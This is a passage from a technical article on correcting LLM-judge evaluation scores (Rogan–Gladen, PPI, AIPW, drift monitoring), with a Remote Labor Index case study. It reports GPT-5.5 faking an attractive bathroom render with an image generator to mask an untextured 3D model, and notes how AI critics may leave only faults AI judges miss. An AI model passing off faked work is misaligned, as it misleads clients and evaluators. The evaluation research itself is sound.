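Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides removes the passes that the judge would give even if all the work were bad. Dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) then restores the differences that the judge has shrunk. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

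true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge from that section, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, passes 60% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad work equally often. When J is 0, the judged rate contains no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. A small J is also a problem, because the formula divides any error in the judged rate by J. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and ten points when J is 0.1.

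*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a value that low. Mistral Large judged answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Fiedler recommends checking and reporting J before trusting any corrected score, and treating every estimate with more caution when J is low.

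The formula can also return impossible values. The judge in the example passes 30% of bad work, so it should pass at least 30% of any set of work. If it passes only 25% of a small sample, the corrected rate is −8%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%. A result far outside that range suggests the measured error rates do not apply to the work being graded, which can easily happen when they come from another model's answers, as with the Remote Labor Index.

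The correction extends to scales with more than two grades. The evaluator inverts a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250, the judge gave 312, and the correction brought this down to 265. But a table for six grades contains 30 error rates, and there are few examples of rare grades from which to estimate them, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades first.

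### What the correction costs

The error rates come from a limited calibration set, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainties with the delta method, which multiplies the variance of each estimate by the square of its effect on the result. The variance of the corrected rate is A + B + C, divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², where:

- A = judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / n
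- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀
- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

Here n is the number of judged items, m₀ the number of bad items in the calibration set and m₁ the number of good ones. With 1,000 judged items and 100 calibration items of each class, A = 0.00024, B = 0.000525 and C = 0.000225 in the example. They add up to 0.00099, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of this, or 5.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus about 10 points.

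The uncorrected score has a margin of only 3 points, but its interval is centered around 60% and excludes the true rate. Running the judge on more items barely reduces the corrected score's margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. With unlimited judged items, A would disappear, but the margin would only fall from 10.3 to 8.9 points.

Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class of the calibration set. Otherwise, a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 items would seem to have a known error rate of zero. In simulations with the same sample sizes and error rates, the 95% interval with this adjustment contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few true rates.

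### Dividing the calibration labels

An equal split between good and bad calibration items is often not the best one. If most of the work is bad, most of the judge's mistakes will be false passes, and it pays to measure specificity more precisely. For a judge with both rates close to 1, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest at roughly this ratio:

bad items / good items = (1 / judged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

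The error rates are unknown at the start, so the paper proposes labelling a pilot set of about ten items per class, estimating the ratio from it, and using that estimate to divide the remaining labels.

In the example, the rule gives 107 bad items and 93 good ones, which narrows the margin by only a tenth of a point compared with an equal split. The rule matters more when the judged rate is extreme. If the same judge passes 35% of the answers, the corrected rate is 8%. An equal split then gives a margin of 14.6 points, and the rule's split of 153 bad items and 47 good ones reduces it to 12.2.

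Nobody knows an item's class until a person has graded it. If 8% of the answers are good, a person must grade about 560 of them to find 47 good ones, and those 560 grades would be enough on their own to estimate the true rate to within about 2 points. So the rule is most useful when the evaluator knows the classes in advance, for example from planting the errors or from already having a labelled collection. The evaluator then has to assume that the judge errs as often on those items as on the work under test.

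### The Chatbot Arena results

Lee and colleagues used Arena votes on six early chatbots, including GPT-4, the first Claude and Vicuna-13B. They paired each model's answers with those of randomly chosen opponents and defined its true win rate as the share of pairs in which the human voter preferred it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then judged the same pairs. The researchers split the pairs at random 100 times, each time using 10% for calibration and 90% for testing, and averaged the results.

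The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, with wide margins of 9 to 13 points depending on the model. Three other judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, showed the same pattern. In some cases the raw verdicts also put the models in the wrong order, and the correction improved the ranking.

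This is a favourable test for the method. The calibration and test pairs were drawn at random from the same collection and involved the same model under test, so the judge's error rates could differ between them only by chance. The votes are also the truth by definition, since a win rate is a share of votes. With a rubric, any bias in the human grades would pass into the corrected score.

The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and average the human labels. In the example, 200 randomly chosen labels would estimate a true rate of 50% with a margin of 6.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the corrected judge, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of judged items is unlimited, the corrected judge cannot be more precise than human labels alone at any true rate unless both rates exceed about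 85%. At 90% each, it is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on the Arena reached this region, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier instruction-following benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini reached it.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator wastes information. It uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled items were good, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of it. The steps are:

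1. Run the judge on everything and average its scores.
2. Have people grade a random subset of the items.
3. On that subset, subtract the judge's score from the human grade for each item, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the judge's overall average.

In the example, the judge passes 60% of answers overall. If people grade 200 random answers and find 100 good, and the judge passed 90 of those and 30 of the bad ones, then the pass rate on this subset is 60% for the judge and 50% for people. The average difference, human minus judge, is −10 points, so the PPI estimate is 50%. This method doesn't require dividing by J or estimating sensitivity or specificity, and it works the same way for a score out of 100.

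If the judge also scores 1,000 other answers, the variance is the sum of two parts:

variance = variance of judge's scores / 1,000 + variance of (human grade − judge's score) / 200

The PPI variance is 0.24 / 1,000 + 0.19 / 200 = 0.00119, which gives a margin of 6.8 points. That is much narrower than the Rogan–Gladen margin, but practically the same as the 6.9 points from the human labels alone. With a worse judge, PPI would be less precise than the human labels alone.

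A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human labels. The evaluator picks the weight that minimises the variance, based on how closely the judge's scores track the human graders' scores. In the example the best weight is 0.52, and the margin falls to 5.7 points. The last term corrects for chance differences between the labelled items and the rest. If the judge scored the labelled items higher, those items were probably a little better than average, and the estimate should come down.

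Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds generally for pass-or-fail grades in large samples. Rogan–Gladen has the highest variance, PPI has a lower one, and optimally weighted PPI++ has the lowest that any method can reach when the labelled items are a random sample. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate and both error rates to all the data at once, also reaches this minimum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that constrains the fit and can let the judge's error rates vary across types of output.

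For scores on a scale, a single weight may not be enough. If human graders give similar grades to answers the judge scores 4 and 5, but different grades to those it scores 2 and 3, it is more efficient to estimate the average human grade for each judge score and use those averages as predictions. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of such curved relationships, PPI and PPI++ were still unbiased but had wider intervals.

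They also tested the methods on newer Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, 10% of which served as the calibration set. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, often disagreed with the voters, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

Even the best of these results is disappointing. By the usual formula for a proportion, the same 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 25 points wide. The judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed, which is not surprising with such low values of J.

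### When some items are more likely to get a human grade

PPI assumes that every item has the same chance of being graded by a human. Evaluators often check some kinds of work more than others, and then the simple average is biased. Suppose the judge in the example passes 600 of 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrongly, and wrongly fails 50 of the other 400. The evaluator worries most about false passes, so people grade half of the passed answers but only a tenth of the failed ones.

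The 340 graded answers will include about 75 false passes and 5 false fails. The average difference is (5 − 75) / 340, or −21 points, so PPI gives 39% instead of 50%. False passes are overrepresented because the evaluator deliberately searched for them.

The remedy is to weight each graded answer by one over its chance of selection, so that it also represents similar answers that nobody graded. Each graded pass counts twice and each graded fail ten times. The average difference becomes (5 × 10 − 75 × 2) / 1,000 = −10 points, and the estimate is 50% again.

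Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). "Inverse probability" refers to the weights, and "augmented" to the prediction that every item gets, graded or not. The general form is an average over all items:

estimate = average of [prediction + (G / selection probability) × (human grade − prediction)]

G is 1 if a person graded the item and 0 otherwise. The prediction can be the judge's own score, or the output of a model that predicts the human grade from that score and other features, such as the answer's length. If every item has the same selection probability, this is essentially PPI.

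Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends this estimator because it is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. The evaluator sets the selection probabilities and so knows them, which means that bad predictions add noise but not bias. Kim also shows how to set them so that more human graders are assigned to the types of work where the judge predicts human grades poorly. Every answer needs some chance of selection, but very small chances are risky. An answer with a 1% chance counts a hundred times if it is picked, so one unusual answer can change the estimate substantially.

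### When the calibration items differ from the test items

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen estimator, despite its high variance, because it works even when the work in the calibration set differs in quality from the work in the test set. The sets differ in this way when someone graded the calibration set long ago or filled it with difficult cases. Sensitivity and specificity carry over as long as the judge passes good work and bad work at the same rates in both sets, but the average difference between human and judge does not, because it depends on the mix of good and bad work.

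Suppose that 150 of the 200 calibration answers are good, but only half of the test answers are. The judge passes 135 of the good calibration answers and 15 of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 75%, the same as the human rate. PPI therefore calculates an average difference of zero and leaves the test set's judged rate at 60%. Rogan–Gladen still estimates a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which correct the rate to 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the test set's true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's between 25% and 75%.

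The table compares the methods on the running example, which has 1,000 judged answers, 200 human labels and a true rate of 50%. The margins are for a calibration set that matches the test set.

| Method | 95% margin | Estimate if 75% of calibration items are good | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | ±3.0, around 60% | 60% | (uses no calibration set) |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | 75% | Share of good work |
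| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 | 50% | Sensitivity and specificity |
| PPI | ±6.8 | 60% | Average judge error |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | about 68% | Mix of work and judge's errors |

PPI++ does worse than PPI in the mismatched case because it gives more weight to the human average, the part that doesn't carry over.

The advantage of Rogan–Gladen depends on the judge responding only to whether an answer is good. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of question may also affect its verdicts, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. The correction would also be inaccurate if failures were subtler in one set than in the other, as with JudgeEval's error rates. Evaluators who can label a random sample of the actual test items avoid this problem and should generally use PPI++, or AIPW if some items are more likely to be selected than others. Rogan–Gladen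 is for evaluators who have to rely on old labels and have good reason to think the judge's error rates still apply.

### How many labels a judge can save

Even the most efficient method can't get more out of a judge than the judge knows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit as the variance from human labels alone divided by the variance with the judge's help. A factor of 2 means that 100 labels plus a judge are as good as 200 labels. For pass-or-fail grades and a random labelled sample, they prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit:

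savings factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones on the same items. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. Even with a million judged answers, the 200 human labels can give an estimate at most as precise as 320 human labels would give alone.

Their main result, which concerns frontier models, is that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested model's answers, and at least half the time, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor at most 2. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time. A real judge with 90% accuracy or less is therefore no more accurate than one that passes everything, and its verdicts can't contain much information about which answers are wrong.

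High agreement does not guarantee any savings. If human graders pass 90% of a model's answers and a judge passes 90% at random, the judge will agree with them 82% of the time and have no average bias, but the savings factor is exactly 1.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability raised the factor somewhat, but it still did not exceed 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

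The limit also affects the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the labelled items are a random sample of the test items and the judge can grade unlimited items, the estimator's variance is the variance from human labels alone times (1 − ρ²) / ρ². The correction therefore reduces variance only when ρ² is above 0.5. So whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, averaging the human labels is at least as precise as using them for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

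The limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4 if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model, and Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings wherever grading is much easier than doing the task. Rubrics may create that situation, since checking whether an answer mentions a drug interaction is easier than knowing that it should. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini with the Rogan–Gladen correction beat human-only grading, a result that by the same formula requires ρ² above 0.5. HealthBench looks less promising, because the LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on it agreed with physicians about as often as a judge that approved everything probably would.

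Practical savings tend to be smaller than the theoretical limits. In simulations, Arawjo finds a factor of about 1.5 at a ρ² of 0.4, where the limit is 1.67, and recommends 0.4 as the minimum for a useful judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used PPI++ to measure how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give. The judging cost $946, or roughly $50 for each label saved, but 3,000 judged searches gave almost the same precision.

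Later work has extended the limit more than disputed it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, considers the comparison of two versions of an AI agent on the same tasks, which is what developers usually want to know before a release. A new version tends to succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks as the old one, so the difference between them depends on the few tasks where they part. Under simplifying assumptions, including a judge with the same error rates for both versions, Li derives:

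savings factor for the difference − 1 = (savings factor for one version − 1) × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' true results across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Suppose a judge has a factor of 1.6 for a single version, the correlation between results is 0.7, and the correlation between errors is 0.3. The factor for the difference is then only 1.26. In Li's data, with 80 human-labelled or test-checked tasks, adding the judge made the interval for the difference 5% narrower, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

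## The Remote Labor Index: a calibrated judge that overrated newer models

In the Chatbot Arena tests, Lee and colleagues calibrated the judge on answers from the same model they wanted to score. Most evaluators would rather calibrate a judge once and use it on every later model, because human grades are the main expense. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried this in 2026 on its Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. The judge matched the human pass rate on four older agents, but on two newer models it passed more than twice as much work as people did.

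### How people grade the projects

The index consists of 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The work ranges from architecture and 3D modelling to audio editing and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare what it delivers with the professional's version.

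Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work as a whole. A score of 1 means no, 2 means yes, and 3 means yes and better than the professional's work. Three evaluators grade each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Manus, the best agent in the original 2025 tests, reached 2.5%.

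The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Chance agreement could be about as high because nearly all the work fails, so the figure doesn't show whether they passed the same projects. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable the evaluators had marked as successful. This audit catches false passes but not false fails, so any bias left in the human grades is probably towards strictness.

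### One threshold for every model

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses an AI agent as its judge. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge by tuning a single threshold until its overall pass rate on four agents (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) matched human graders' 3.3%. They then ran it on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, whose work it had never graded. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human graders passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 8.33%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

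These percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the judge accepted 43. For Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 and the judge accepted 45. People accepted 32 of the four earlier agents' 960 deliverables, a total calculated from the individual rates on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. With the threshold, the judge accepted about the same number.

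The judge and the people accepted the same number of the earlier agents' deliverables, but not necessarily the same 32. We don't know the judge's sensitivity, but we can bound its false-pass rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. For the earlier agents, the rate was at most 3.4%, which would mean that all 32 of the judge's passes were among the 928 deliverables that people rejected. For GPT-5.5, it was at least 12.4%, because even if the judge's 43 passes included all 15 acceptable deliverables, the other 28 were among the 225 that people rejected. So the false-pass rate more than tripled, whatever the sensitivity was on either group.

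| Sensitivity | False passes, four earlier agents | False passes, GPT-5.5 | False passes, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 12.4% | 11.4% |

The true increase was probably much more than threefold, because threefold would be right only if the judge was useless on the old work and perfectly sensitive on the new work. If it recognised 80% of acceptable work in both cases, its false-pass rate rose about twentyfold. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since even the smallest possible difference for GPT-5.5, 9 percentage points, is more than five standard errors if we treat the deliverables as independent.

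The Rogan–Gladen correction would have increased the overrating. Since the threshold makes the judge's rate equal to the human rate at 3.3%, the correction leaves 3.3% unchanged and raises every higher rate. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 17.9% to 21.7%. Prediction-powered inference would have left the score at 17.9%, because it adds the average difference between human and judge on the old agents, and that difference was about zero.

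Strict human evaluators could account for part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and better work should produce more borderline cases. But if the judge was right about GPT-5.5, people must have wrongly rejected 28 of its deliverables, almost twice as many as they accepted.

### Why the newer failures passed

The Center for AI Safety argues that grading this work takes much the same skills as doing it. An evaluator has to open the files in professional software and use it competently, which current agents do poorly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had faked with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was untextured and badly shaped. A judge can discover this only by opening the model and inspecting the geometry.

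This explains why the judge was lenient with GPT-5.5, but poor software skills alone should have made it just as lenient with the earlier agents. The agents' failures probably changed too. In the 2025 tests, Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. Scale AI, the data company that developed the index with the Center, describes an agent that was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated rings that didn't match each other. A judge can reject work like that without opening any specialist software. As agents stop making such obvious mistakes, a larger share of their remaining failures will be ones the judge can't detect.

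The Center also ran the newer models differently, adding a second AI agent as a critic. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This may have made the judge's task harder, because revising with an AI critic removes the faults that an AI reviewer can detect and leaves the rest. The Center does not report testing this, but a simple test would be to run the judge on work the same models produced without the critic.

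### The bias of a transferred correction

The Remote Labor Index is one example of a general problem. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias that results when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one set of work and uses them to correct an agent's score on another. In large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the agent's true success rate plus a bias B:

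B = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)] / J₀

The symbols are:

- θ is the agent's true success rate.
- s is the judge's sensitivity on this agent's successes, and s₀ its sensitivity on the calibration set.
- t is the judge's specificity on this agent's failures, and t₀ its specificity on the calibration set.
- J₀ is s₀ + t₀ − 1, the Youden's J of the calibration set.

The first term is the error from a change in sensitivity, weighted by the share of successes. The second is the error from a change in specificity, weighted by the share of failures. Dividing by J₀ magnifies both. The bias is zero if neither rate has changed, or if the two errors cancel.

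For GPT-5.5, θ is 0.0625. If we again assume a sensitivity of 0.8 for both sets, the first term is zero. Specificity fell from 0.993 to 0.862, so the second term is 0.9375 × 0.131, or 0.123. Dividing by J₀, which is 0.793, gives a bias of 15.5 percentage points, the difference between the true 6.25% and the "corrected" 21.7%.

Most of the work on this benchmark still fails, so almost any change in specificity directly affects the score, while a change in sensitivity has little effect. For example, a fall in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.5 would lower GPT-5.5's corrected score by only 2.4 points.

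The derivation assumes that the judge responds only to the work, not to the name of the agent that produced it. Even such a judge can therefore be biased between agents, because they produce different kinds of work. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. If a judge detects a faked render 30% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will detect it only 22% of the time.

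### When the ranking survives

The judge's rates were far too high, but the Center found that it ranked the models much as humans did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The Center therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, though the correlation comes from only a handful of models.

Ameur and colleagues' formula shows when this can go wrong. If agent a is truly better than agent b, the corrected scores reverse their order exactly when

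B for agent b − B for agent a > θ for agent a − θ for agent b

The order changes when the worse agent's extra bias is larger than the better agent's real lead. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 2.1 points in the human grades. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the bias is 14.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 15.5 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 gains about one point and stays behind.

The judge also correctly ranked the newer models above the older ones, but here its bias happened to favour the better models. If a new model completed only 2% of projects but its failures looked as convincing as GPT-5.5's, the judge would rank it well above Opus 4.6, which completes 4.2%. Newer models are not always better on this benchmark; Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.25%, below several older agents.

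Ameur and colleagues simulated a ranking of four agents 250 times. They gave the Rogan–Gladen correction the exact error rates for the calibration data, so any bias came from applying those rates to other agents. Its largest bias was 24.5 points, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly. When people graded a random sample of each agent's work and AIPW combined those grades with the judge's, the largest bias was below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

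The simulation is semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are still needed. The size of the bias depends on how strongly they made the judge's errors vary. The random audit's success is less surprising, because AIPW stays unbiased even with a poor judge if the human grades are right.

### Separate error rates for different kinds of work

An evaluator could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of work, but this takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided work into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and required at least five good and five bad calibration examples per group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of a new agent's work. With 4,800 labels, they covered about 80%, but the corrected score was still off by an average of 7.7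 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's own work reduced the average error to about 2 points, however many old labels there were.

For work without calibration data, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, the 80% of an agent's work that the calibration data covers contributes 44.5 points to its success rate. The remaining 20% could be all failures or all successes, so the true rate must be between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%. An estimate that assumed the judge had the same error rates on long tasks as on short ones was 43.1%, which is below that range.

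The same reasoning applies to missing human grades. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an initial result of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest on the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators had graded only 218 of its 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before it could finish. Its rate would be 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects and 23.8% if it had passed them all. The Center's report puts the rate at 15.8%.

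### Long tasks and web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of human-graded agent work that evaluators can use to look for this kind of variation. It contains 1,302 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent using websites. Four models produced them on five benchmarks, with tasks such as finding a listing and making an offer. Six experts graded the attempts as successes or failures. On a subset that a second expert also graded, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

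Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges, and none had a precision (the share of passed attempts that were correct) above about 70%. The most precise, a GPT-4o judge, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, which suggests that it passed about a fifth more attempts than the experts did. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed too few attempts. Their precision was 83.8% but their recall was only 55.9%, because a fixed rule may not recognise an unexpected but valid solution. The GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 63% on tasks that require interpreting images to 95% on basic office software. Some of that range may reflect how often the agents succeeded, since precision falls when fewer attempts are successful.

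Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of these data by trajectory length. In the shortest third, the sensitivity of three judges was 84%, 88% and 88%. Among the long trajectories, including those that hit the step limit, it was 18%, 36% and 48%. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents produced biases from +9.7 to −18.6 points. Ameur and colleagues warn that they did not rerun this analysis and that it doesn't show that length itself causes the drop. Long tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons.

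If the figures are right, the effect on a comparison could be large. Suppose two agents each succeed on 40% of tasks, and a judge wrongly passes 10% of each agent's failures. One agent's successes are all short, so the judge passes 88% of them. The other's are all long, so it passes only 36%. The measured success rates will be 41% and 20%, even though the agents are equally good. Here the judge is too strict with the unfamiliar work, whereas on the Remote Labor Index it was too lenient. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a transferred judge errs in a particular direction.

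### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

So far the judge has stayed the same while the work changed. The judge can also change while the work stays the same, because most LLM judges run on a company's servers and the company may update the model without notice. If a product's scores then fall, its developers need to know whether the product or the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking this with anchors. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of items, the anchors, and the evaluator records the average gap between their grades and the judge's. The current judge then rescores a random anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap moves, the judge must have changed.

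It is difficult to decide when the gap has moved enough. A common method is to run a significance test on the most recent scores after every new observation. With a 5% error rate per test and hundreds of tests, false alarms are almost inevitable. In Li's simulations, they occurred in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts an account with an imaginary dollar and stakes part of it on each rescored anchor, betting that the judge has become stricter. The evaluator uses a second account to bet that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and each account has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. With five criteria there are ten accounts, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks them. In the simulations it was about 3%.

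Li tested this on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on a collection of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on a collection of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Even with the larger set, detection was slow, taking a median of about 500 items on the chatbot answers.

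A second set of accounts monitors the scores of new work for a decline. When both sets raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes the alarms to a change in the judge unless the anchor alarm came much later than the other. Li tested the rule by giving the judge a stricter prompt, and the rule correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers. In half of those runs the product had also become worse. By design, the rule does not determine whether that has happened until someone has recalibrated the judge. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item.

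However, anchors would not have revealed the problem on the Remote Labor Index. If the Center had rerun the same judge on the four earlier agents' deliverables, the judge would again have passed about 3.3% of them. Fixed anchors detect a change in the judge, but people have to grade some of a new model's work to check whether the judge grades it accurately. If the judge's grades on the anchors are stable but its gap from human grades is different on the new work, the work has changed.

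### What a fresh audit costs

On the Remote Labor Index, an evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average and every deliverable needs three evaluations, so grading all 240 projects takes about 137 hours. Scale Labs says this makes it difficult to test new agents often. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the grading costs about $6,800. But running the agent is expensive too. The Center allows most models to spend up to $50 per project, or $12,000 in total.

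Checking the judge takes much less work. If its old error rates still held for GPT-5.5, with a sensitivity of 80%, about 89% of its passes would be correct. People grading 20 of the 43 deliverables it passed would then expect to find two or three mistakes. But at least 28 of the 43 passes were wrong, so they would find about 13. This check takes about 11 hours of grading and is enough to show that the calibration has failed, though not to estimate the automation rate.

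Estimating the rate takes more grades. An audit of 12%, the share in one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, would cover only 29 projects here. A simple average of those grades would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to be very useful when the true rate is 6%. Precision depends mainly on the number of graded projects, not their share of the total.

The judge's verdicts can save some work in a larger audit, even though its pass rate is almost three times too high. Suppose people grade all 43 deliverables that the judge passed and a random 40 of the 197 that it failed, which takes about 47 hours. Each acceptable deliverable among the 40 then counts about five times, as in AIPW. If the judge had wrongly failed three acceptable deliverables, the estimated rate for these 240 projects would have a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points if people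 graded 83 projects chosen at random.

Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if, to save more, auditors check the result as the grades come in and stop once it looks clear, because every extra check is another chance to be misled. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after every item, up to 3,000 items. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A betting method similar to Li's raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

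## SWE-bench Verified: using an imperfect human review as the reference

SWE-bench Verified uses tests instead of a rubric to grade patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A patch passes only if it passes every test. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the benchmark's results with the decisions of people who maintain the software. The case is relevant here because those decisions are an unreliable reference. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so METR had to correct the reference before using it.

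### Two graders for the same patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. The AI agent sees the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has solved the problem. The others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

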